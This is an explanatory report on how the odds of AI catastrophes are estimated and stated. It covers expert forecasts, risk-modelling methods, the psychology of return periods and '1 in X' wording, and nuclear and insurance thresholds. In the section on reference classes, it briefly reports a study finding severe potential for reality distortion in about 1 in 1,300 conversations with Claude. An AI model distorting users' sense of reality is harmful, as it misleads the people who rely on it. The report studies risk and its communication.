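An expert might think there is a 13% chance that advanced AI poses a constant hazard of 2% a year and an 87% chance that it poses none. This expert would forecast a risk of 1.1% by 2030, 5.0% by 2050 and 10.1% by 2100, almost exactly the panel's medians. The hazard is constant in each case, but the overall hazard falls over time because every year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that AI is safe. The expert believes the return period is either 50 years or infinite, which rules out 700 years.

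A second expert might expect all the danger to come from one step, such as the launch of a later kind of system. If the launch has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance that the launch happens is 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 100% by 2100, the forecasts for a catastrophe by those dates are exactly 1%, 5% and 10%.

These experts would want different policies. The first would see a benefit in switching off dangerous systems in 2040, because that would end the yearly risk. The second would want to know whether the launch had already happened. If it had, switching the systems off would achieve nothing. If it hadn't, the priority would be to make the launch safer or prevent it.

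The hazards in the table are also only approximate, because they are calculated from median forecasts, and the medians for 2030 and 2050 may come from different people. Suppose one expert forecasts 0.1% for 2030 and 5% for 2050, a second forecasts 1% and 1.5%, and a third forecasts 8% and 9%. The medians are 1% and 5%, which imply a yearly hazard of 1 in 485. But calculating each expert's hazard first gives about 1 in 400, 1 in 3,950 and 1 in 1,830, so the median hazard is 1 in 1,830. The institute could avoid this problem by calculating each person's hazard before taking the median.

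The return period also depends on how the forecasts are averaged. Samotsvety's six forecasts for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined them by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%, or a return period of about 98 years at a constant hazard. The median, 13%, gives 72 years, and the ordinary average, 17%, gives 53.

A single figure for AI would also have to combine the scenarios, which requires a probability for each. If rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, the risk by 2100 would be 4%. At even odds it would be 6%. An earlier LEAP survey doesn't supply these probabilities. Experts predicted that 23% of the panel would describe progress by 2030 as rapid, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance, because someone who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to disagree. The Forecasting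 Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to correct its wording to reflect this distinction.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

The same panel gave far higher odds for a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The expert figure implies an average hazard of about 1 in 25 a year. A return period makes more sense for an event of this size, because the world could go through several of them.

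In a Delphi study published in 2026, 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Participants in a Delphi study answer questions in several rounds and see one another's reasoning before revising their answers. Catastrophic outcomes in this study included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. Assuming no new efforts to reduce the risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, equivalent to a hazard of about 1 in 21 a year. With practical, cost-effective safety measures, that estimate fell to 12%, or about 1 in 39 a year.

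For roughly the same years, the LEAP experts' forecasts imply a hazard of 1 in 450 even under rapid progress. Different definitions of catastrophe probably explain most of this gap. The Delphi threshold of a million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, about a thousandth of LEAP's threshold, and a purely financial loss could also meet the Delphi definition. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up, and the two studies had different respondents and scenarios.

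The 24 figures also can't be combined into a total risk, because the categories overlap and one disaster could make others more likely. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but only if the risks were independent. The study did not include a question about the chance that at least one would happen.

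Legal thresholds can be lower still. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A yearly rate for "AI catastrophe" means little without a stated threshold.

### Building a rate from a chain of steps

Analysts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps and estimating the probability of each one, a method called *probabilistic risk assessment*. Jackson and colleagues trace its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Few reactors had operated for long, so engineers couldn't estimate the rate of serious accidents by counting them. They used *event trees*, which start with a fault such as a loss of coolant and follow what happens if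 each safety system works or fails, and *fault trees*, which start with the accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

The yearly rate for one path through an event tree is the frequency of the initial fault multiplied by the probability of each later failure, given the failures before it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the backup cooling then fails one time in 100, and the operators fail to recover one time in 10, that path leads to an accident once in a million years. The total rate is the sum of the rates for all paths that lead to an accident.

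*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to people who misuse AI. It multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Because historical data is scarce, experts estimate many of these figures as ranges. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times to get a range for the yearly damage.

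Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a worked example for a single scenario, an epidemic caused by one person or a very small group. Righetti estimated how many people have the necessary ability, how many of them would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die. The table compares the estimates for today's baseline with those for a hypothetical future in which AI helps much more with both the technical work and the planning, and nobody adds new safeguards.

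| Estimate | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People with the ability | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for the yearly chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The return period falls from about 670 years to about 100. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the yearly chance rises only sevenfold because the people who gain the ability are less likely, on average, to attempt an attack. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which assumption to challenge, which isn't possible with a single number from an expert.

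The range is still very wide. With AI help, the return period ranges from about 8 to about 670 years. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The medians were 0.1% a year for the baseline and 0.6% with AI help. Their similar answers are only modest support, because the reviewers worked with the same model and much the same thin evidence.

Multiplying uncertain numbers increases the uncertainty. If each of six factors could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction and the errors were independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 15. If all the errors went the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 729. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current AI risk models assume independence and rarely justify it. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related. For example, better AI could increase both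 the number of people who attempt an attack and their chance of success.

AI is also harder to break into parts than a reactor. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares a neural network with a power grid. Engineers can measure and combine the failure rates of a grid's generators and transformers, but a neural network has no such separable components. The paper adds that an average time between failures isn't enough, because developers keep changing AI systems and the systems may themselves find new ways to fail. In its method, assessors place each risk in a band spanning a factor of ten or more and record the assumptions behind that estimate.

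A range reflects the uncertainty here better than a precise figure, but even a correct range will go out of date. Righetti's 1.0% applies to a particular level of AI capability without new safeguards, so it would be a yearly rate only while capability and safeguards stayed the same.

### Counting near misses

Another approach starts from *precursors*, smaller incidents that could have become catastrophes. The calculation is

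catastrophes per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

If there were 20 serious AI incidents a year and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the return period would be 5,000 years. Analysts can count the incidents, but they have to estimate the chance that one becomes a catastrophe from an assumption about how severity is distributed.

A common choice is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an incident rarer by the same factor. If that factor is ten, only one in 8 billion fatal incidents would kill 8 billion people. If it is about three (the square root of ten), one in 90,000 would. A few years of data on small incidents can't reliably distinguish between these two factors, even though the resulting estimates differ almost 90,000-fold.

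Freitas-Groff tried this with "critical" AI incidents and several possible distributions. The highest estimate was about a 0.1% chance that current AI systems would kill everyone over 50 years. Freitas-Groff called the method "tenuous" and a "poor fit". One reason for doubt is that the worst disaster may not be a larger version of ordinary incidents. Estimating its chance from them would then be like estimating the chance of a hurricane from a record of snowmelt floods.

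Even the count of incidents is unreliable. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper worried that developers publicise successes more readily than failures, and that sources disagree widely about how much damage an incident did. It is also often unclear whether AI contributed; public databases of software vulnerabilities, for instance, typically don't record AI's role even when other sources confirm it. A rise in reported incidents could therefore reflect more danger or better reporting.

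### Are these numbers only opinions?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that speculation about AI gets "laundered through pseudo-quantification". An expert's 1% for an AI catastrophe looks the same as a flood engineer's 1%, but it may be based only on that expert's impressions, whereas the flood estimate is based on a record that other engineers can check. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such forecasts, which concern rare or unique events in systems that are not purely physical.

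A single probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it, as Lohn (2026) explains in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Suppose a die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. Someone might use the visible faces to put the probability of a star at one in three, but the evidence guarantees only one star in six and allows for as many as four. The uncertainty comes partly from the randomness of the roll and partly from ignorance of the hidden faces. Lohn thinks that ignorance dominates in AI risk, and proposes that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. An expert who says 25% might have substantial evidence on both sides or almost none on either.

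This objection applies more strongly to return periods than to probabilities, because "once in 485 years" suggests that somebody has measured a repeating process. Researchers may mean something much vaguer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reports that a 10% figure inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Defenders of forecasting reply that numbers let people find out who is wrong. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can track whose predictions about AI come true. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about risk models. If a model predicts that AI will increase some kind of damage tenfold and the damage doesn't change, its builders know to revise it. A prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder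 to disprove.

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on long-term risks to humanity, which also included shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well and clearly beat educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated AI progress. This error matters because catastrophe forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves, and it suggests that even good forecasters can share a mistake.

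The LEAP survey allows more tests of this kind. Reported losses from cybercrime in the United States were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 under slow AI progress and $31 billion under rapid progress. For 2031, the forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. The FBI publishes the actual figures, so researchers can score the forecasts, but only those for the scenario that comes true.

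A good score on forecasting cybercrime helps in judging someone's forecast of a catastrophe only if people who disagree about the catastrophe also disagree about the nearer event. Even then, it doesn't show that the catastrophe forecast is right. Suppose one theory of AI implies a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2100 and another implies 0.1%, and an observer thinks the theories equally likely, for an average risk of about 5%. If a warning event by 2030 is 60% likely under the first theory and 10% likely under the second, the event would raise the observer's estimate to 8.6%, and its absence would lower it to 3.1%. If the event were equally likely under both theories, the observer would learn nothing about which was right.

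Without such warning events, experience changes the estimate very slowly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using Bayesian methods to update expert estimates as new evidence arrives. An expert might start with an estimate of 1% a year and give it the same weight as a record of one catastrophe in 100 years. After ten years without a catastrophe, the estimate would be one in 110 years, or 0.91% a year. Even this small reduction assumes that AI is as dangerous in the tenth year as in the first.

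## How do people misread return periods and small yearly odds?

A risk figure can mislead readers even when the calculation behind it is sound. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) writes, "Engineers speak in probabilities; the public hears schedules." Psychologists and geographers have tested how people read such figures, mostly with floods and medical risks. None of the flood or medical studies covered AI, and the flood studies did not test odds that change from year to year, so applying their results to AI failures is an inference.

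### The belief that a flood is due

If the yearly odds of a flood are constant, the chance of one this year doesn't depend on when the last one happened. Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn (2017) suspected in *Expressing Flood Likelihood* that return periods lead people to think otherwise. Someone who expects exactly one 10-year flood per decade would think another was unlikely just after a flood, and overdue after ten years without one. They call this the "flood is due" effect.

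The American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages* describes a study of how 243 college students judged flood risk. Each student saw one of three diagrams of flood levels on an imaginary creek in the American West. One diagram labeled the levels with return periods, another with yearly percentages, and the third with only the letters A, B and C. The researchers told some students that a flood had reached the 10-year level (or 10%, or A) last year, and told the others that this had last happened ten years ago. The students then marked a line without numbers to show how likely they thought another flood was.

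Students who saw return periods thought a flood was more likely if the last one was ten years ago than if it was a year ago, while students who saw only letters thought the opposite. The date of the last flood made the least difference to students who saw percentages.

The researchers worried that the diagrams and the lack of water levels had skewed the results, so they ran a second experiment with 803 people online. The "due" effect was larger than in the first experiment, and so was the opposite effect among people who saw no figures. People who saw percentages showed neither effect. They still overestimated the risk, but by less than the other groups, and they were not significantly less concerned about it.

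The students who saw only letters may not have been making a mistake, because when nobody has said how often a creek floods, a flood last year is evidence that it floods often. In real rivers, wet years also tend to follow wet years. The people who saw return periods had less excuse, because they already knew the odds and nothing in the experiment suggested that a dry decade should raise them.

Someone who judged by the calendar that another AI catastrophe wasn't "due" for decades could relax at the wrong time, because the odds can depend on whether the developer has fixed what caused the last one. If a faulty release would cause ten catastrophes before its developer withdrew it, the first would mean that more were coming. If the developer had found and fixed the fault, the odds would be lower afterwards.

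### What do residents think a "100-year flood" is?

For *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, Ludy and Kondolf (2012) surveyed a new housing development in Stockton, California. Much of it lies below sea level, behind a levee that officials had certified against the 100-year flood. The researchers sent questionnaires to 500 households and received 114 usable replies. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had a university degree.

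About a third of respondents (34%) said they were familiar with the term "100-year flood", but only three people (2.6%) defined it correctly. Another 31% said they understood it but gave a wrong definition, most often a major flood that comes every 100 years.

Almost two-thirds of the respondents also rated their flood risk as low or nonexistent, and most thought a flood was about as likely as a house fire. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of a fire was about 4%, compared with 26% for a flood larger than the 100-year flood.

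American rules also contributed to this confidence. They treated land behind such a levee as outside the floodplain, so sellers did not have to warn buyers and lenders did not have to require flood insurance. Sixty percent of respondents said nobody had told them of the risk, and none had ever had a flood in their own home. The 1% standard had in effect divided the area into "floodplain" and "not floodplain", and people outside the floodplain assumed they were safe. An official limit on AI failures could similarly lead people to assume that any system within the limit is harmless.

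The survey's response rate was only 23%, so it may not represent the whole development. Its respondents may have been unusually alert to floods, since 20% had bought flood insurance, compared with about 1% of Americans outside official floodplains.

University degrees didn't help much in Stockton, and a later survey, done after Hurricane Harvey flooded parts of Texas, suggests why. *A once-in-one-hundred-year event?* (2021) found that whether people interpreted flood terms correctly depended mainly on whether they understood independent probabilities. Neither education nor having lived through a recent severe flood, or near one, made a statistically significant difference.

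### Does a clearer wording worry people less?

A wording that people understand better may also make them less likely to protect themselves. Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and Effective?*, looked for this problem in a preliminary survey of a flood-prone community. They asked residents about four descriptions of the same risk: a "100-year flood", a flood with a 1% chance in any year, a flood with a 26% chance in 30 years, and a flood map.

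Describing a flood as having a 1% chance each year conveyed uncertainty better than calling it a "100-year flood", but was worse at making people feel concerned or want protection, according to a summary in *Effects of flood risk visualization format on house purchasing decisions* (Dobson, Miles-Wilson and colleagues, 2018).

This seems to conflict with the experiments by Grounds and colleagues, in which percentages caused no significant loss of concern. But Bell and Tobin asked people about floods where they lived, while Grounds and colleagues asked about strangers beside an imaginary creek. The experiments also focused on a 10-year flood, and a 10% yearly chance may sound serious when a 1% chance does not. A developer who reports a very small failure rate is closer to the 1% case.

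More concern isn't always better. If the term "100-year flood" worries people because they think one is overdue, they are worried for a bad reason, and the same misunderstanding would reassure them after the next flood.

Bell and Tobin also asked residents what worried them most about floods. Forty-nine percent chose the depth of the water, 42% chose depth and frequency together, and nobody chose frequency alone, which is all a return period gives. Residents responded better to physical descriptions, such as water reaching the doorstep. If people think about AI the same way, a failure rate will mean little to them unless it comes with a description of the harm.

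### Yearly odds or odds over decades?

The 26% wording gives readers the risk over 30 years, so they don't have to calculate it. Bell and Tobin found potential problems with it, but it did best in two flood-prone towns in New York when judged on both understanding and persuasion. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people perceived more danger when they read about flood risk over several decades rather than one year. Longer periods seem to make a risk feel larger, but the evidence that they help people understand it better is weaker.

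One reason to give the longer period is that people often fail to notice how small risks accumulate. In a classic study, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) asked why so few American drivers wore seat belts. The chance of dying on any one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, which is easy to ignore. But an American might make 40,000 trips in a lifetime, which raises the chance to about 1 in 90. The chance of a disabling injury rises from about 1 in 100,000 per trip to 1 in 3 over a lifetime. People who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered a single trip. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990) found that people also tended to underestimate how quickly the chance of pregnancy grows over years of contraceptive use.

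A single chatbot query, like a single car trip, can carry a very small risk. If a failure occurs once in a million queries, someone who sends ten queries a day has less than a 0.4% chance of seeing it in a year. That person might reasonably ignore it, even if it happens to thousands of other users every day.

When people convert yearly odds into a longer period, they may confuse a 1% chance of a flood in one year with a 1% chance over a century, according to the hydrologist Richard Vogel, quoted in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*. Another mistake is to add up the yearly odds, which would make a flood certain within 100 years. The correct chance of at least one such flood in that time is 63%.

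### Why "1 in 200" sounds likelier than "5 in 1,000"

The same probability can seem larger or smaller depending on the numbers used to express it. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) asked Italian volunteers to rate medical and other risks from "extremely low" to "extremely high". Each person saw only one of two wordings of the same probability.

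| Risk | People | Wording A | Wording B | Average rating, A | Average rating, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 63 | 1 in 200 | 5 in 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Hepatitis A | 80 | 1 in 200 | 5 in 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Down syndrome | 100 | 1 in 12 | 10 in 120 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Down syndrome | 66 | 3 in 48 | 10 in 160 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Domestic violence | 87 | 2 in 5 | 40 in 100 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The ratings are out of 7, except in the third row, where they are out of 11. The wording made a significant difference in the first three rows, where one version began with "1 in", but not in the last two. This suggests that the smaller denominator alone doesn't explain the effect. In the malaria study, "1 in 200" also made people more worried (5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.2), although they thought the disease was equally severe.

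Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) found a weaker effect in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*. Three of their five replications found no statistically significant difference. When they combined their results with the original ones (1,131 people in total), the average difference was 0.42 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw "1 in X" would give a higher rating than one who saw the other wording about 62% of the time. People who were good with numbers were just as susceptible.

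People seem to perceive a risk as lowest when it is written as a percentage. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people perceived a risk as 30 percentage points higher when it was written as "1 in x" than when it was written as a percentage. Ratios out of 100 and 1,000 raised perceived risk by 11 and 13 points. But the smallest risk in that experiment was 0.1%, and the gap may already have been narrowing at that level. Many AI failure rates are far lower, so the effect may not be as large for a rate of one in 10 million.

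Sometimes the effect reverses. When people choose between a tray with 3 red jelly beans out of 10 and one with 30 out of 100, they tend to prefer the larger tray, although the chance of drawing a red bean is the same. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a research review, also reports that "1 in 10" can seem less likely than the same ratio in larger numbers. People see both options at once in the jelly bean experiments and only one in most "1 in X" experiments, but researchers have not yet worked out exactly when each effect occurs.

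### Does the wording change what people do?

A higher rating on a questionnaire might not affect anyone's decisions. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) therefore gave 1,039 people in Britain £1 each and made them choose between giving up a few pence for certain and entering a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Some read this chance as "1 in 20" and others as "5 in 100".

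When the certain loss was 5 pence, the two options were equally good on average. In a version that described the lottery as drawing a ticket from a bowl, 29% chose the lottery when the chance was "1 in 20" and 46% when it was "5 in 100". A more abstract description produced a similar gap, 60% against 75%, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

The gap remained when the certain loss rose to 6 pence, which made the lottery the better choice by a penny. It disappeared at 7 pence, when 74% chose the lottery under the "1 in 20" wording and 70% under the other. The wording may therefore influence close decisions more than clear ones. Several of these results only just reached significance, so the exact point where the effect disappears is uncertain.

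These experiments on "1 in X" expressions used people, tickets and pregnancies instead of years, so they can't show whether a similar-looking return period, such as "once in 200 years", makes an event seem likelier than the equivalent percentage does. Return periods did lead to larger overestimates in the flood experiments, but the belief that a flood was due could explain this.

### A percentage of what?

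People can also disagree about what a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days that follow conditions like today's. Most people in New York chose this meaning. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred the interpretation that it would rain 30% of the time, followed by the interpretation that it would rain in 30% of the area.

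The forecast leaves out its *reference class*, the group of cases the percentage is taken from. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical leaflets, recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because the longer sentence identifies both the people and the period.

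People can misread AI failure rates in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude, which a reader could easily take to mean 1 in 1,300 users. If every conversation carried the same risk, someone who had one a day would have about a 24% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. But the risk is much higher for some people and subjects than for others, so we can't tell from the rate per conversation how many users have such a conversation.

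### Do professionals read the figures better?

Experience with numbers may give some protection. Pighin and colleagues repeated the malaria question with 56 doctors, who gave an average rating of 4.5 for both wordings. But the test was too small to show that doctors are unaffected by the wording, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.7 to +0.7, which includes the difference of 0.7 found among patients.

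Other wordings do affect doctors. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug to prevent death from cardiovascular disease. Of the 132 doctors told that the drug would reduce her risk over ten years by 50%, 68% accepted it. Of the 136 told that it would increase her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% did. Both descriptions mean that her risk falls from 2% to 1%.

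This isn't entirely the doctors' fault, because "by 50%" leaves out the starting risk. Those who said yes may have assumed it was much higher than 2%. An announcement that a new AI model halves the rate of dangerous failures also leaves out the starting rate, which might have been 2% or two in a billion.

Flood specialists make mistakes with return periods too. Pielke, in *Nine Fallacies of Floods*, warns against thinking that a 100-year flood occurs once every 100 years, and correctly puts the chance of at least one such flood in 30 years at just over 26%. But the article then gives the chance over 100 years as more than 74%, when the correct figure is 63%. The chance of going 30 years without such a flood is 74%, which may explain the error.

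There is less evidence about how professionals use such figures at work. A UK government review of flood warnings found little information on how organisations that respond to floods use warnings to decide what to do. According to the review, their needs are likely to vary with their scientific background, and one format is unlikely to suit everyone.

### Do pictures and constant denominators help?

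Explaining a probability with an analogy didn't remove the "1 in X" effect. Pighin and colleagues asked 81 patients to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar with either 1 red and 199 white balls or 5 red and 995 white. Those who read "1 in 200" still gave a higher rating, 3.7 compared with 3.1 for the other group.

Pictures worked better. In another of their experiments, half of the 192 participants saw an *icon array*, a grid of small figures with the people affected shown in a different colour. Without the picture, "1 in 10" had an average rating of 7.4 out of 11 and "10 in 100" averaged 5.6. With it, the averages were 5.9 and 6.0. If the picture gave people a more accurate impression of the risk, this suggests that "1 in 10" had made them overestimate it.

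Later results were less consistent. Oudhoff and Timmermans (2015) found that icon arrays did not reduce the effect. In the 2023 lottery studies, Pighin and colleagues found that with an icon array, the wording no longer made a significant difference to how likely people thought they were to lose. About two-thirds of people who had to judge the probability first chose the lottery under either wording, but among those who went straight to the choice, 47% chose it with "1 in 20" and 68% with "5 in 100". A picture may help most when people think about the probability before they act.

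Icon arrays have other advantages. Earlier studies cited in *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* found that they generally work better than bar and pie charts, especially if they show both the people affected and the whole group at risk. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people rated risks of 20% and 33% differently when they saw icons, but gave them equivalent ratings when they saw the numbers as frequencies. The icons also seemed to provoke stronger emotions, which could be a drawback if the aim is to inform people without alarming them.

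Pictures of risk don't always help. Dobson and colleagues asked 18 people in the Bristol area who had bought a home or were looking for one to choose which of two houses to buy. Each person made 108 choices, with the flood risk shown on an official UK map, in a table or on a cartoon of a house. People picked the house with the lower risk least often with the maps. The odds of picking it were about 2.1 times as high with the table and 1.7 times as high with the cartoon. Someone who chose correctly 80% of the time with a map would do so about 89% of the time with the table and 87% with the cartoon.

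The table and the cartoon also gave the likely depth of the water, which the maps did not, so this extra information rather than the layout may have caused the improvement. The sample was also small, at eighteen people, and their preferences differed. Three liked the maps best, and two of them found the frequencies in the other formats confusing.

Using the same denominator throughout is a simpler remedy. The review of healthcare communication found that this makes risks easier to compare, and that people cope best with denominators such as 100 or 1,000. In an experiment by Suk and colleagues (2022), described by Pighin and colleagues, people could donate real money to either of two campaigns that would reduce deaths from an illness by the same amount. One campaign gave the reduction as "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667" and the other as "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". More people chose the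 "1 in X" campaign, where the denominator changed, and it received larger donations on average. Its denominator grew by 486, while the other campaign's numerator fell by only 40. A developer could make a safety improvement look larger by reporting it as "1 in X".

Replacing numbers with words such as "rare" tends to make misunderstandings worse. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of ten studies of medicine leaflets, found that people who read words gave higher estimates of side effects than people who read numbers, by about 10 percentage points for rare side effects and 35 for common ones. Even among people who read numbers, only 9% to 50%, depending on the study, could then give the correct probability.

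Very small risks are a problem for most of these remedies, and even for the research. An icon array for a one-in-a-million failure would need a million icons. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, two of the side effects had probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01%, but participants could answer only in whole percentages. Someone who understood the 0.01% risk would have had to choose between 0%, which would mean it never happened, and 1%, which is 100 times too high.

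## How should the frequency of AI failures be stated?

When the odds change over time, every common format for stating them leaves something out, so a reader can understand a figure and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose an AI service has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, when it handles a trillion queries. The risk per query stays the same, but usage doubles every year, so the yearly chance roughly doubles too. The table describes this risk in five ways.

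| Format | Year 1 | Year 5 | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return period (snapshot) | 1,000 years | about 60 years | The figure will be out of date next year |
| Yearly probability | 0.1% | 1.6% | The odds in every other year |
| Expected events per 1,000 years | 1 | 16 | No year's conditions will last 1,000 years |
| Catastrophes per query | 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in a quadrillion | The growth in usage |
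| Risk over all five years | 3.1% | (same figure) | Over half the risk falls in year 5 |

The return period is the least useful of the five. It halves within a year, which is far too fast to pass Calvani and Perona's test for a reliable snapshot. Other definitions of the return period also give about ten years for the same event.

The economist Quiggin, in *One in 1,000 years?*, asks why people don't just say "a 0.1% chance in any given year". Quiggin's main explanation is that terms like "one in 1,000 years" date from a time when most people didn't think in probabilities. But "in any given year" is accurate only if the probability is the same every year. If it changes, each probability has to name its year, such as 0.1% in 2027 and 0.2% in 2028.

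In *Redefining Terminology of Flood Exceedance Probabilities by Basic Counting*, Brodie (2016) proposed stating flood frequency as the expected number of events per 1,000 years. A 100-year flood would become "10 events per 1,000 years", and if its return period shrank to 70 years, the count would rise to about 14. The denominator stays fixed, so a larger number means more floods. Brodie lists the ability to show such changes in frequency among the format's advantages.

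The format suits AI less well, because no model will be in service for 1,000 years. A failure that happens 25 times a day would be stated as about 9 million per 1,000 years. The count also doesn't show whether failures cluster. Counting events per year, or between two dates, keeps most of the format's advantages without referring to a period longer than any model will be in use.

The rate per query is the right figure for judging whether a new model is safer than the old one, but it leaves out usage.

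Only the risk over a stated period includes the growth in usage. A developer can show when the risk is highest by also reporting the highest yearly figure, here 1.6%. For common failures, the expected number over the period is more useful, because the chance of at least one is already close to 100% and can't rise much if failures become more frequent.

### How do nuclear regulators and insurers keep their figures current?

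Nuclear regulators and insurers use yearly figures for risks that change, and they expect to recalculate those figures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in the UK nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

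A limit per plant doesn't cap the risk from all plants together. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year, one of them would have such an accident about once a century.

An operator who wants to modify an American plant in a way that affects its licence can use the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174. The operator recalculates the yearly frequency of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. The regulator then looks at the increase and the new total:

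- If the increase is below 1 in a million per reactor-year, the regulator will normally consider the change.
- If the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the total must also be below 1 in 10,000.
- If the increase is larger than that, the regulator will not normally consider the change.

The total matters because small increases in risk add up. A hundred modifications that each added 1 in a million would together add 1 in 10,000. An AI developer that compared each update only with the previous version could likewise let the total risk rise a lot.

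The "1-in-200-year" standard for European insurers applies to losses over the next 12 months. Article 101 of the EU's Solvency II directive requires an insurer to hold enough capital to cover those losses with 99.5% probability. The calculation must include the new business the insurer expects to take on during that period, so it depends on a forecast of exposure. Insurers repeat it at least once a year, and without delay if their risks differ significantly from their assumptions. Many policies last only a year, so an insurer can raise its prices at renewal if losses have become more likely.

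AI developers could copy these habits more easily than the calculations, because a neural network has no parts like pumps or valves whose failure rates an engineer could combine.

### Are there numerical limits for AI?

Koessler and colleagues distinguish a *risk threshold*, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, from a *capability threshold*, which limits what a model may be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. A risk threshold might, for example, bar a new system from raising the chance of a cyberattack that costs more than a certain amount by more than a set number of percentage points. AI companies had published only capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because testing what a model can do is much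 more reliable than estimating risk.

A risk threshold needs a time period. One suggestion is 12 months, which might fit the business cycle. But a terrorist might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so the deaths would fall outside that period. A developer could avoid this problem by counting all the harm that a year's use eventually causes.

Acceptable frequencies in other industries vary too widely to offer much guidance. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 1 million for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, and 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

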